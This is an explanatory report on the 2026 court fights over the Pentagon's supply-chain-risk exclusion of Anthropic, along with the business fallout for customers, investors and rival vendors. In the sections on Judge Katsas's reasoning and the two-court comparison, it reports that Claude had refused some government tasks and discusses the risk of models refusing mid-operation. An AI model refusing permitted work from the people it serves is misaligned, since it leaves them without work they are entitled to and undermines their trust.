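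Later events also made the fear of sabotage harder to believe. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration with Amodei. Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. Although an official might reasonably accept more risk in a cybersecurity tool than in a weapon, a developer that wanted to sabotage the government could do a lot of damage from inside the NSA's networks.

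The ruling also bears on the prediction that exclusion frightens other companies. Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it manages its own contracts than when it uses its power over the public. Lin held that these measures belonged in the second category, partly because making a public example of a company works by deterring others, presumably AI developers and defence contractors here. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter an ordinary speaker. But that legal test depends on how a reasonable person would respond, so Anthropic could meet it without proving that any other company had changed its policy.

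### No chance to respond

Lin also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee. The government must normally hear a company before it both damages the company's reputation and removes a legal right, such as the right to compete for public contracts. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied this rule to Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Under that precedent, the Pentagon should have notified Anthropic, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing.

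Anthropic knew the Pentagon disliked its terms but did not learn the factual basis for the designation until after it had sued. The government said it could hear the company's objections after the designation, which the law allows in an emergency, for instance when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. Lin found no such emergency. The six-month phase-out left plenty of time to exchange letters, although it does not prove there was no danger, because the Pentagon needed time to replace Claude. Even a short exchange could have corrected the mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models before Hegseth relied on it.

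### The secondary boycott

Lin called Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic a "secondary boycott". The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban and asked her to disregard it, arguing that Hegseth could not have meant to exceed his powers. Lin replied that Hegseth had called the decision final and had never withdrawn it. Law firms had already warned clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon could also enforce the ban without any formal step, by giving future contracts to companies that had obeyed it.

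Judge Lin struck down the ban along with the designation, and refused to delay her order by a week. MeriTalk reported that she also ruled against eight other agencies that had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. The government won on some points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not sufficiently developed the argument, and she found that five other agencies had taken only interim steps.

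Fortune predicted that the government would fight the ruling. On 2 September, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) still described an appeal only as a possibility. The ordinary deadline for appealing in a civil case against the federal government is 60 days, which is 26 October if counted from the date of the ruling. The earlier appeal, against the March injunction, was on hold only until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it did on 25 September.

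### Three uses of Claude by one contractor

Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and choose another vendor, but does not let it punish Anthropic for its refusal beyond that. Suppose, for example, that a contractor uses Claude to run its payroll, builds it into maintenance software for civilian airlines, and has a Pentagon contract for a missile's guidance system. On the missile contract, its engineers might use Claude to write code or build the model into the guidance system itself.

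| Use of Claude | Under Hegseth's statement | Under the section 3252 designation | Under the August ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Airline software | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing code for the missile | Forbidden | Allowed, according to the government's lawyer | Allowed unless the contract forbids it |
| Running inside the missile system | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed unless the contract forbids it |

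Payroll is the easiest case, because the regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its government work. The airline software is outside the Pentagon's national security systems, although Trump's order would have stopped a federal agency from buying a version that included Claude. More surprisingly, the government's lawyer agreed at the March hearing that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. If the Pentagon's main fear was hidden faults, code written by Claude would seem to be a way to introduce them. The lawyer's answer also fits poorly with the instruction of 5 March, which told officials to write the restriction into all contracts.

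The Pentagon keeps considerable power under the last column. It may require that a missile not contain Claude and refuse any bid that doesn't comply. A rule against contractors using Claude for payroll would be much harder to defend, since payroll is unrelated to what the Pentagon is buying. But a losing bidder rarely knows all the reasons for a decision, so officials could favour companies that avoid Anthropic without saying so.

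Under Lin's ruling, whether an agency may cancel a contract depends on the reason for the decision as well as its reach. An agency may cancel its Claude subscription because another model is cheaper or better, but not to carry out Trump's order. Lin rejected the agencies' description of their cancellations as routine choices between software products, because several had announced that they were following the president. She also said that the government may not end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, a point its lawyer had declined to concede. This limit on switching suppliers is difficult to enforce. Trump and Hegseth had published their reasons on social media, but a more discreet official would leave a court much less evidence.

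The contractor could not rely on Lin's ruling alone, because it left the exclusion under the 2018 law in force. A divided D.C. Circuit panel then upheld that exclusion, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Lawyers at Blank Rome, writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which for this company would mean giving up Claude even for payroll.

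## The 2018 supply chain law and the D.C. Circuit ruling

The exclusion that remained in force after the California ruling is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Hegseth invoked this law on the same day as section 3252, over the same dispute. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion separately and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. By then the Pentagon had agreements with all three of Anthropic's main rivals and had moved most of its work off Claude.

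### How FASCSA works

The Pentagon used section 4713 of Title 41 (Public Contracts) of the U.S. Code. It lets the head of any executive agency exclude a supplier, so NASA or a civilian department could use it too. It covers almost every kind of information technology, including cloud services and products with embedded software.

FASCSA also defines supply chain risk more broadly than section 3252, which requires an "adversary" who might subvert a system. FASCSA covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Most of the legal dispute was about these differences.

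The 2018 law lets an agency exclude a supplier when buying something. The agency can reject a bidder that fails a supply chain requirement or scores badly on one, find that a company is not a responsible supplier, or tell a contractor not to use a particular subcontractor. The law does not list removing software that the agency already runs, though an agency does not normally need a special law to stop using a product.

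Before an agency can exclude a company, its chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend doing so. The agency must then notify the company, disclose as much of its reasoning as security allows, and give the company 30 days to object. After considering any objections, the agency head must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency must also explain to Congress what the alternatives were and why they would not have worked.

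If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head can exclude the company first and notify it later. The agency must then send the notice as soon as practicable, promptly consider any reply, and change its decision if the reply justifies it. It must also review every exclusion once a year.

A company cannot challenge such an exclusion in an ordinary trial court. According to the law firm Jones Walker, § 1327 of the same title sends these challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, over decisions that Hegseth had made together.

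### From the March determination to the September ruling

On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). He relied on the urgency exception, and Anthropic received the notice by email the next day. The removal order required staff to remove the company's products within 180 days and to act "as soon as practical". The appeals court dated the order to 6 March and other accounts to 5 March.

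The exclusion was much narrower than Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (8 April 2026), the Pentagon had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, begun removing Claude, and forbidden contractors to use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. Contractors could still use Claude in work for anyone else. It is less clear whether they could use Claude to write code for a Pentagon system, because a company that sells subscriptions to a programming tool may not count as a subcontractor.

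On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending, or at least to hear it quickly. According to the case file, the company warned of cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It also pointed to a contradiction: the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while telling contractors that the same product was too dangerous to use.

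On 8 April, the court refused to suspend the exclusion, in an unsigned statement from Judges Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson. They did not decide whether the exclusion was lawful, and said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which they had found little precedent. They based their decision on a comparison of harms. Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover from the government, but the judges questioned how much. Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and had told employees that Claude had risen to second place in the App Store. The judges also saw no sign that Anthropic had become less willing to speak out during the litigation.

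The judges weighed this against the burden of making the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during an active conflict. They probably overstated that burden. The California injunction, issued two weeks earlier, had not forced the Pentagon to keep Claude, and a suspension in Washington would not necessarily have done so either. But a suspension would have made it harder for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of contractors' work.

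The judges agreed to speed up the case and asked the parties three questions. Two concerned whether Hegseth had yet taken a procurement action that the court could review. The third, which became the main factual issue, was whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them to the Pentagon.

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao seemed inclined to accept the Pentagon's answer. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas's worry that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

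The Pentagon had meanwhile given Anthropic its delayed chance to object, sending it a supplemental notice on 19 March with supporting material that included Michael's memo. Anthropic replied, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. Later that month the court combined Anthropic's second petition with the first and ordered another round of briefing that ran until August.

### Judge Katsas's reasoning

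Katsas wrote the September opinion and Rao joined it. They first had to decide whether an American company that states its restrictions openly can be a supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that Congress had aimed the law at hostile states and other bad actors. Katsas instead relied on the ordinary meanings of the law's words. According to CCIA, which had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, he read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive or secrecy. Katsas said the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

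Anthropic said it had no back door into Claude and no remote "kill switch". Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon could in principle keep a version whose behaviour it already knew, but he thought this unrealistic because the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, the risk was that a future model might refuse something the current one would do.

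Defense News quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail. Claude's past refusals of government tasks and the Venezuela episode gave the court some evidence that this could happen. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority left it to the president and the defence secretary to balance this risk against the dangers of an AI that is too loosely constrained.

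On less intrusive measures, Katsas wrote that separating contractors' harmless uses of Claude from the others would have required "a granular inquiry into every possible use". He wrote that Hegseth could avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of that inquiry by making a "clean break".

This overlooks a middle option. The Pentagon could have banned Claude from a category of systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons, without examining individual uses. Hegseth's other designation, signed the same day, did almost exactly that, because section 3252 covers only national security systems. A category rule would leave some borderline cases, but far fewer than reviewing each use would.

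The majority also excused the missing advance notice. Katsas reasoned that even if Hegseth had been wrong to claim urgency, the mistake had done no harm, because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. But by the time Hegseth considered Anthropic's objections, he had already announced his decision publicly and was defending it in two courts, so he might have been easier to persuade beforehand. Waiting would also have done little harm. If the Pentagon had sent a proper notice on 3 March, the 30 days for a reply would have ended on 2 April, with most of the removal period still to come. The one real drawback is that contractors could have gone on adding Claude to their Pentagon work for another month.

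### A refused contract term or punished speech

Anthropic's First Amendment claim failed because Katsas found "no causal connection" between the company's advocacy on AI safety and its exclusion. He agreed that the Constitution protected the advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints this part of the opinion.

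Katsas pointed to the order of events. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon signed a contract with it in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post that also complained at length about the contract. Katsas wrote that such language "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether an official action is lawful.

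This is good evidence that the Pentagon did not punish Anthropic for its general views on AI. It is weaker evidence about February, when Amodei's public refusal was both a contract decision and a criticism of the government. In its April order, the appeals court counted public criticism against the company, as Michael had in his memo. The court cited Amodei's description of Pentagon statements as "just straight up lies" to show how far the relationship had deteriorated. If public criticism can be evidence that a vendor is no longer trustworthy, it is hard to distinguish a loss of trust from a penalty for speaking.

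### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have struck down the exclusion because FASCSA did not authorise it, so she did not decide the First Amendment question. She argued that "manipulate", in a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, refers to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She found support in the law's legislative history and concluded that Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes.

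Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a supplier can extract data for innocent reasons. Both points favour Katsas. But if any skilful control of a product were enough, Congress would hardly have needed to mention sabotage, which favours Henderson. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sided with Henderson, arguing that legislators' statements about the law's purpose fit the threats she described better than the majority's dictionary-based reading does.

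Henderson also warned that, under the majority's definition, whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, the majority had treated a contractor's willingness to enforce its own contract as if it made manipulation certain.

OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon shows how broad the definition is. OpenAI's classifiers control how the product works and can deny a function, so they fit Katsas's definitions at least as well as Claude's trained refusals do. A vendor can therefore sign the contract term and still fall within the definition. An agency head would also have to find that the risk was significant and exclusion necessary, but courts defer heavily to such findings when they concern national security.

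Katsas's approach has an advantage for the government over Henderson's, because the Pentagon may be unable to tell why a model refuses a task, and a well-meant refusal during an operation can do as much damage as a malicious one. But under Henderson's reading the Pentagon could still decline to buy the model, so the disagreement mostly affects contractors and vendors' reputations.

### Two courts on the same facts

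The D.C. Circuit ruled 29 days after Judge Lin did in California. In early September, Anthropic argued that its California victory should carry weight in the D.C. case, and the government urged the judges to reject that argument (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic touts district court win in appellate blacklisting fight*).

| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
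| Which law applies? | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who can pose a risk? | An adversary | Any person |
| Can an openly stated restriction be a risk? | No, the law targets hidden sabotage | Yes, whatever the motive |
| Can Anthropic control Claude? | Not after deployment, and the Pentagon can test new versions | Yes, by training each new version |
| Did the Pentagon consider milder measures properly? | No, the record discusses none | A clean break was permissible |
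| When should Anthropic have been heard? | Before the designation | Afterwards was enough |
| Why did the government act? | Largely because of Anthropic's speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The two courts disagreed less than their results suggest about whether Anthropic could stop a use after deployment. Lin found that the company had no technical means of doing so, and Katsas did not base his decision on a hidden ability to do so. Claude might still refuse a task in the middle of an operation because of training it received months earlier, without anyone at Anthropic deciding at that moment that it should. Lin relied on the Pentagon's testing to catch such refusals, while Katsas gave more weight to unpredicted refusals and to the military's need for new versions.

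Unpredictable refusals are a problem with every frontier model. Anthropic differed from other vendors in refusing to promise that the Pentagon could use its models for every lawful purpose, but such a promise would not make a model's behaviour more predictable.

Both decisions about supply chain risk can stand because they rest on different statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, because that law defines supply chain risk more narrowly. Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under FASCSA, and Lin's judgment does not bind that court. The Pentagon therefore can't enforce the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, but it can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

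The statutes do not explain why the judges disagreed about speech. The same officials made both designations on the same day, yet Lin found direct evidence that they were punishing Anthropic's speech and Katsas found no connection. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban, which went far beyond the contract and looked more like punishment. The courts also viewed the government's reasons differently. Lin called them an "empty invocation of national security", while the D.C. Circuit thought that questions of national security called for "more deference". Each ruling governs a different government action, so the orders do not conflict, but at least one court has probably misjudged why Hegseth acted.

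### Whether other suppliers made exclusion unnecessary

FASCSA's test of milder measures ought to make the number of other suppliers matter, and that number changed while the case was going on.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Anthropic's rivals with agreements for classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Hegseth excludes Anthropic | 2 (xAI and OpenAI) |
| 8 April | The court refuses to suspend the exclusion | 2 |
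| 3 June | Hegseth refuses to reconsider | 3 (Google had joined) |
| 25 September | The court upholds the exclusion | 3, with about 90% of the work moved by 10 September |

Having more suppliers makes excluding one less necessary and less harmful to the buyer. In early March, the Pentagon still relied on Claude for classified work and rival companies had only just signed, so removing Claude at once would have hurt the military badly. By September the Pentagon could exclude Claude with little disruption, but it could also protect its own systems by buying from someone else. A buyer with many alternatives can therefore threaten exclusion more credibly, even though it has less need to. Henderson's warning to the replacement vendor is also more serious because a company with three competitors on the same networks is easier to punish than a sole supplier.

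The "trapped in amber" argument also depends on the number of suppliers. If Claude is the only model available, the Pentagon must accept each new version or fall behind. With three other suppliers, it can reject a new Claude and use a competitor's newer model. Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the facts it had at the time. That rule would favour Hegseth's choice in March more than his refusal to reconsider in June.

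The D.C. Circuit did not treat switching suppliers as sufficient. Its April order weighed the burden of an unwanted vendor without mentioning other suppliers. In September, the majority's concern about milder measures was Claude's presence in contractors' products, which the Pentagon would not remove by changing its own purchases. This is a fair objection to relying on substitution alone, because a contractor might prefer Claude however many alternatives there are.

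But the alternatives also make a milder rule easier for contractors to follow. A contractor that may not use Claude on a particular project can use ChatGPT or Gemini there and keep Claude elsewhere. Such a rule would also have let the government wind down its relationship with Anthropic more quietly, which Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* contrasted with the public rupture that occurred.

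FASCSA's annual review, first due by about March 2027, gives the Pentagon an occasion to reconsider the exclusion. Having three established replacements would give officials a reason to ask whether it is still necessary, but they could just as easily conclude that there is no hurry to readmit a vendor they no longer need.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit (en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the majority's definition gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the required notice by asserting urgency in "a single conclusory sentence", and that the court should not have excused this as harmless.

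The third argument concerns due process. Anthropic contends that earlier decisions of the same court require the government to give notice before a national security designation unless it shows a particular need to act first. The company complains that it received less protection than groups the government accuses of being foreign terrorist organisations. Finally, the petition cites Hegseth's words about the company's "ideology" and Lin's finding that speech motivated the parallel designation.

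The conflict with Lin is a weaker reason for a rehearing than a conflict with the D.C. Circuit's own precedents would be, because an appeals court doesn't have to follow a trial court in another region. The ruling's reach would also be a stronger reason, since any agency can use FASCSA and no other appeals court can interpret it differently. According to the petition, fifteen outside briefs had supported one side or the other, including one from 149 former judges and one from former national security officials. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the petition.

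Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that sided with the executive. These cases show that its judges are willing to overturn such rulings, but the odds that they will take this case also depend on how many similar requests they turned down in the same years. When Morse wrote, the petition was still pending and the exclusion remained in force.

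## What other companies did after the exclusion

Critics of Anthropic's exclusion predicted that the company would lose customers and investors. They also expected other vendors to stop selling to the Pentagon, or to drop or hide their own usage restrictions. Only the vendors' reactions would be a chilling effect in the usual sense, but Anthropic's losses also matter because they show other vendors what they could lose by refusing. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and its supporters in court, so the conduct they reported deserves more weight than their forecasts.

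### Customers who left or spent less

Anthropic's executives described the first losses in declarations filed with the lawsuit on 9 March, ten days after Hegseth's announcement. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their figures, which cover both past events and projections.

| What the executives reported | Amount | Observed or projected |
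|---|---|---|
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million combined | Observed |
| A partner's switch to a rival model for work at the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected sales | Observed switch, projected loss |
| A paused contract | $15 million | Observed |
| A financial technology customer's contract, cut from $10 million to $5 million | $5 million | Observed |
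| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Projected |
| Sales to defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50% to 100% of that revenue | Projected |
| Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" | Projected |

Judge Lin's March opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the largest observed loss in stronger terms, saying that three deals worth over $180 million fell apart just before closing, whereas merely disrupted negotiations might have resumed. She also noted that potential partners had demanded the right to end their contracts unilaterally, and that three government contractors had left Anthropic or received government instructions to do so.

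Companies that leave because the government tells them to are obeying an order rather than acting out of fear. The same is true of the State Department, where staff wrote in February that they were to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The financial technology customer is better evidence of fear, because it probably had no Pentagon system to protect, yet it said the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit more money to Claude. More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, but these inquiries don't show that any of them cancelled.

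The designation left other companies with practical questions. Trade associations asked whether the Pentagon would reject products already on sale if Claude had written some of the code. Small developers worried about free software libraries that might contain a few lines from Claude. In a later brief, trade associations representing government contractors reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said members had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. These groups had a financial interest in the outcome, and the passages the court quoted contain no figures, but those passages describe actions companies took as well as their fears.

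Some large customers stayed with Anthropic. O'Brien and Toropin reported that Microsoft's lawyers had concluded the designation allowed the company to keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. On the day of Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic had similarly told its customers that a designation could legally apply only to their work on Pentagon contracts.

Anthropic described the damage differently in public and in court. On 5 March Amodei wrote that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers. Four days later, according to the March opinion, his finance chief, Krishna Rao, warned the court that it could cost from hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars, depending on how broadly customers interpreted it. Both could be right, because Amodei was describing the designation's legal reach and Rao was estimating how customers would react, including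 those who read it more broadly than the law required. But Amodei was also trying to reassure customers, while Rao was trying to persuade a judge that the harm was urgent.

### What Anthropic's revenue shows

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing. The growth rates in the same report imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the company's exclusion. The observed losses in the March declarations, including expected sales lost when the partner switched, total about $300 million, or less than two days of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

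In March Lin wrote that the government's measures "would cripple Anthropic", but they plainly had not done so by September. The revenue figures are much less useful for deciding whether Anthropic lost a substantial amount of business, because demand for AI was growing so quickly. If third-quarter revenue would have been $18 billion without the exclusion, for example, then Anthropic lost $1 billion in three months, but an outsider would have seen revenue multiply by twelve instead of thirteen and could not have noticed the loss.

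A shortage of computing power could also hide the loss of customers. Fortune reported that Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that it was struggling to serve all its customers. A company in that position can sell a lost customer's capacity to someone else, which keeps its revenue steady even though the exclusion drove the customer away.

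The March injunction makes the comparison even harder. Rao's projection assumed the government's measures would remain in force. But the injunction took effect in early April, about five weeks after Hegseth's post, and barred the Pentagon from enforcing his ban on all commercial dealings, the measure most likely to frighten ordinary business customers. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the injunction had limited the immediate effects. Strong revenue after April therefore does not prove Rao's warning wrong. The exclusion under the 2018 supply chain law stayed in force throughout, but it covered only Pentagon work.

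The third quarter also ended five days after the D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion, so any loss of customers because of the ruling would show up in the fourth quarter at the earliest.

In a second government action, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models at the time, on 12 June. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Almost all of the withdrawal was in the second quarter, so it cannot have directly reduced third-quarter revenue by much, though customers who switched to a rival in June may have stayed there. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The June order or the Pentagon dispute could have caused some of the slowdown, but few companies could have repeated the second quarter's growth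 anyway.

Revenue broken down by type of customer would be more informative than the total. If sales to defence contractors had fallen behind sales to similar companies with no Pentagon business, the exclusion would be the obvious explanation, because general growth in demand and the June order should have affected both groups.

### Investors

Rao also told the court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. At least one investor, 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars over the dispute. Because of its close ties to the president's family, the firm had reasons most investors did not share to avoid a company he was attacking, so its decision is weak evidence about other investors.

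Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds was disappointed that the two sides had made the matter public, but expected little damage because it was "really just one contract". The Pentagon agreement was reportedly worth about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the episode would help the company overall because it had won millions of supporters. Claude had just become the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Android's stores.

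One of the six had recently sold their stake, but Mathews does not say why. Six is too small a sample to show what Anthropic's roughly 270 smaller investors thought, though the largest investors had more influence anyway. Two of the largest, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a solution. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to a Semafor report that Mathews cites. Jassy may have been protecting Amazon's cloud business with the Pentagon. He also met Amodei around that time, so he may equally have been trying to stay on good terms with both sides.

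Investors as a group did not withdraw. In late May Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, The Next Web reported, up from $380 billion in the round before the dispute came to a head. Even without the new money, the company's value had more than doubled. The round was at least 65 times as large as the investment that 1789 Capital had abandoned. It closed while the injunction was in force and after Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a quarter. Investors might have paid even more without the dispute.

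Anthropic still considers the government a risk to its business. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported on 2 October that Anthropic had warned in its stock market prospectus of lost revenue, disruption and harm to its reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found the Pentagon among the risks in the version filed on 26 October. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and Anthropic's list also includes human extinction. The warnings are therefore better evidence of what could go wrong than of losses that had already occurred.

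### Vendors that might stop selling to the Pentagon

On the day of the deadline, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that experts thought other AI companies might conclude from the clash that working with the Pentagon could mean losing control of their own technology. In a brief submitted on 10 March, Microsoft (2026) argued that the designation gave contractors no equivalent of the Pentagon's own six-month phase-out. They would have to check every product they supplied to the Pentagon, rebuild some of them, and perhaps ask to change their contracts. Microsoft said that if a vendor's product could become unusable overnight because of someone else's contract dispute, companies would change how they approached both government and commercial partnerships, and some might give up government work.

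Microsoft wanted to protect its own business. It had built Anthropic's models into products it sold to the Pentagon, and it asked the court for a temporary pause so that existing contracts could continue. Its point about uncertainty is still a good one, because it knew of only one comparable public order, issued in 2025 against the foreign company Acronis under related legal powers. With so few precedents, an American vendor had little basis for estimating its chances of exclusion, and a cautious one might assume the worst.

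In an October brief that Vincent described, 17 former national security officials made the broader prediction that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". They reasoned that the ruling governs every company that sells to the Pentagon because no other court can revisit it. They also argued that the government had chosen the punishment first and found its reasons later, which would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour. The group included Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, who all held senior posts under Democratic presidents, though according to the brief many members served under both parties. The signatories do not appear to have had a commercial stake. Their brief is an informed argument about what the ruling permits, but they do not report in it that any contractor had left.

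So far, no frontier developer is known to have stopped selling to the Pentagon because of the exclusion. All three of Anthropic's main rivals signed agreements for classified work, and the Pentagon's list of eight companies in May included Reflection, a startup that had not received one of the 2025 awards. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* described the industry as supporting Anthropic in public while Anthropic's competitors rushed to take over its work.

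Those companies, however, are the least likely to be deterred, because they are large or well funded and several already had extensive government business. Any deterrent effect would probably appear first among smaller firms that had never sold to the Pentagon and decided not to start. Such firms do not announce that decision or appear in contract records.

No public survey or dataset seems to measure how many companies have entered or left military AI work since February 2026. The Pentagon could count first-time and established bidders on comparable AI contracts before and after the exclusion, but a drop could have other causes, such as smaller companies' inability to keep up with frontier models. Without such counts, the signatures of eight prominent companies are not enough to establish whether the market has lost potential suppliers.

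### Vendors that might drop or hide their limits

In her August ruling, Lin wrote that the government's measures were "risking significant chilling effects" in the contracting industry. This is more cautious than the section's heading, "The Challenged Actions Threaten to Cripple Anthropic and Have Chilled Speech", which suggests that she had found an actual chill. She relied largely on the briefs. The trade associations said that their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Neither passage identifies a vendor that had changed a usage restriction.

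Many groups outside the industry also supported Anthropic. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) had co-signatories ranging from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to the libertarian Cato Institute. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) asked the D.C. Circuit for permission to support Anthropic's request for temporary relief, and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Taxpayers Protection Alliance* (2026) backed Anthropic in California. Their support shows how widely people worried about the precedent. But these groups do not sell AI to the Pentagon, so their filings are not evidence of what vendors privately decided.

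Court briefs are poor evidence of whether employees were silenced. The 38 employees who signed were willing to speak publicly, and any colleagues who decided that signing was too risky would not appear in the record.

Microsoft's brief is evidence that the exclusion did not deter companies from speaking out, at least the largest ones. The day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft, a major Pentagon contractor, told a court that the designation was vague and unprecedented. It also said that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or let machines start a war on their own. The Pentagon still included Microsoft in the May agreements less than two months later. However, Microsoft phrased its position as a view about how anyone should use AI and did not threaten to withhold its products.

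Some people think OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term because they had seen what happened to Anthropic, which would make their acceptance an example of a chilling effect. Henderson's dissent warned that any replacement vendor would face the same threat. Wanting the contract would explain their acceptance equally well, but other details of the companies' behaviour can help to distinguish the two motives.

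| What to look at | A vendor that feared exclusion would | A vendor that wanted the contract would | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Change its terms after the threat | Change them whenever a contract was on offer | xAI's deal became known before the ultimatum, OpenAI's came on the deadline, Google's about two months later |
| Size of the concession | Give up more than the contract requires, perhaps for other customers too | Give up only what it must | OpenAI kept and published limits; the terms for Google and xAI are not public |
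| Public comment | Avoid criticising the government | Have less reason to stay silent | Altman called the designation a frightening precedent |
| Response to court rulings | Become firmer when Anthropic wins and more compliant when it loses | Change little | No frontier developer is known to have changed its military terms in response |

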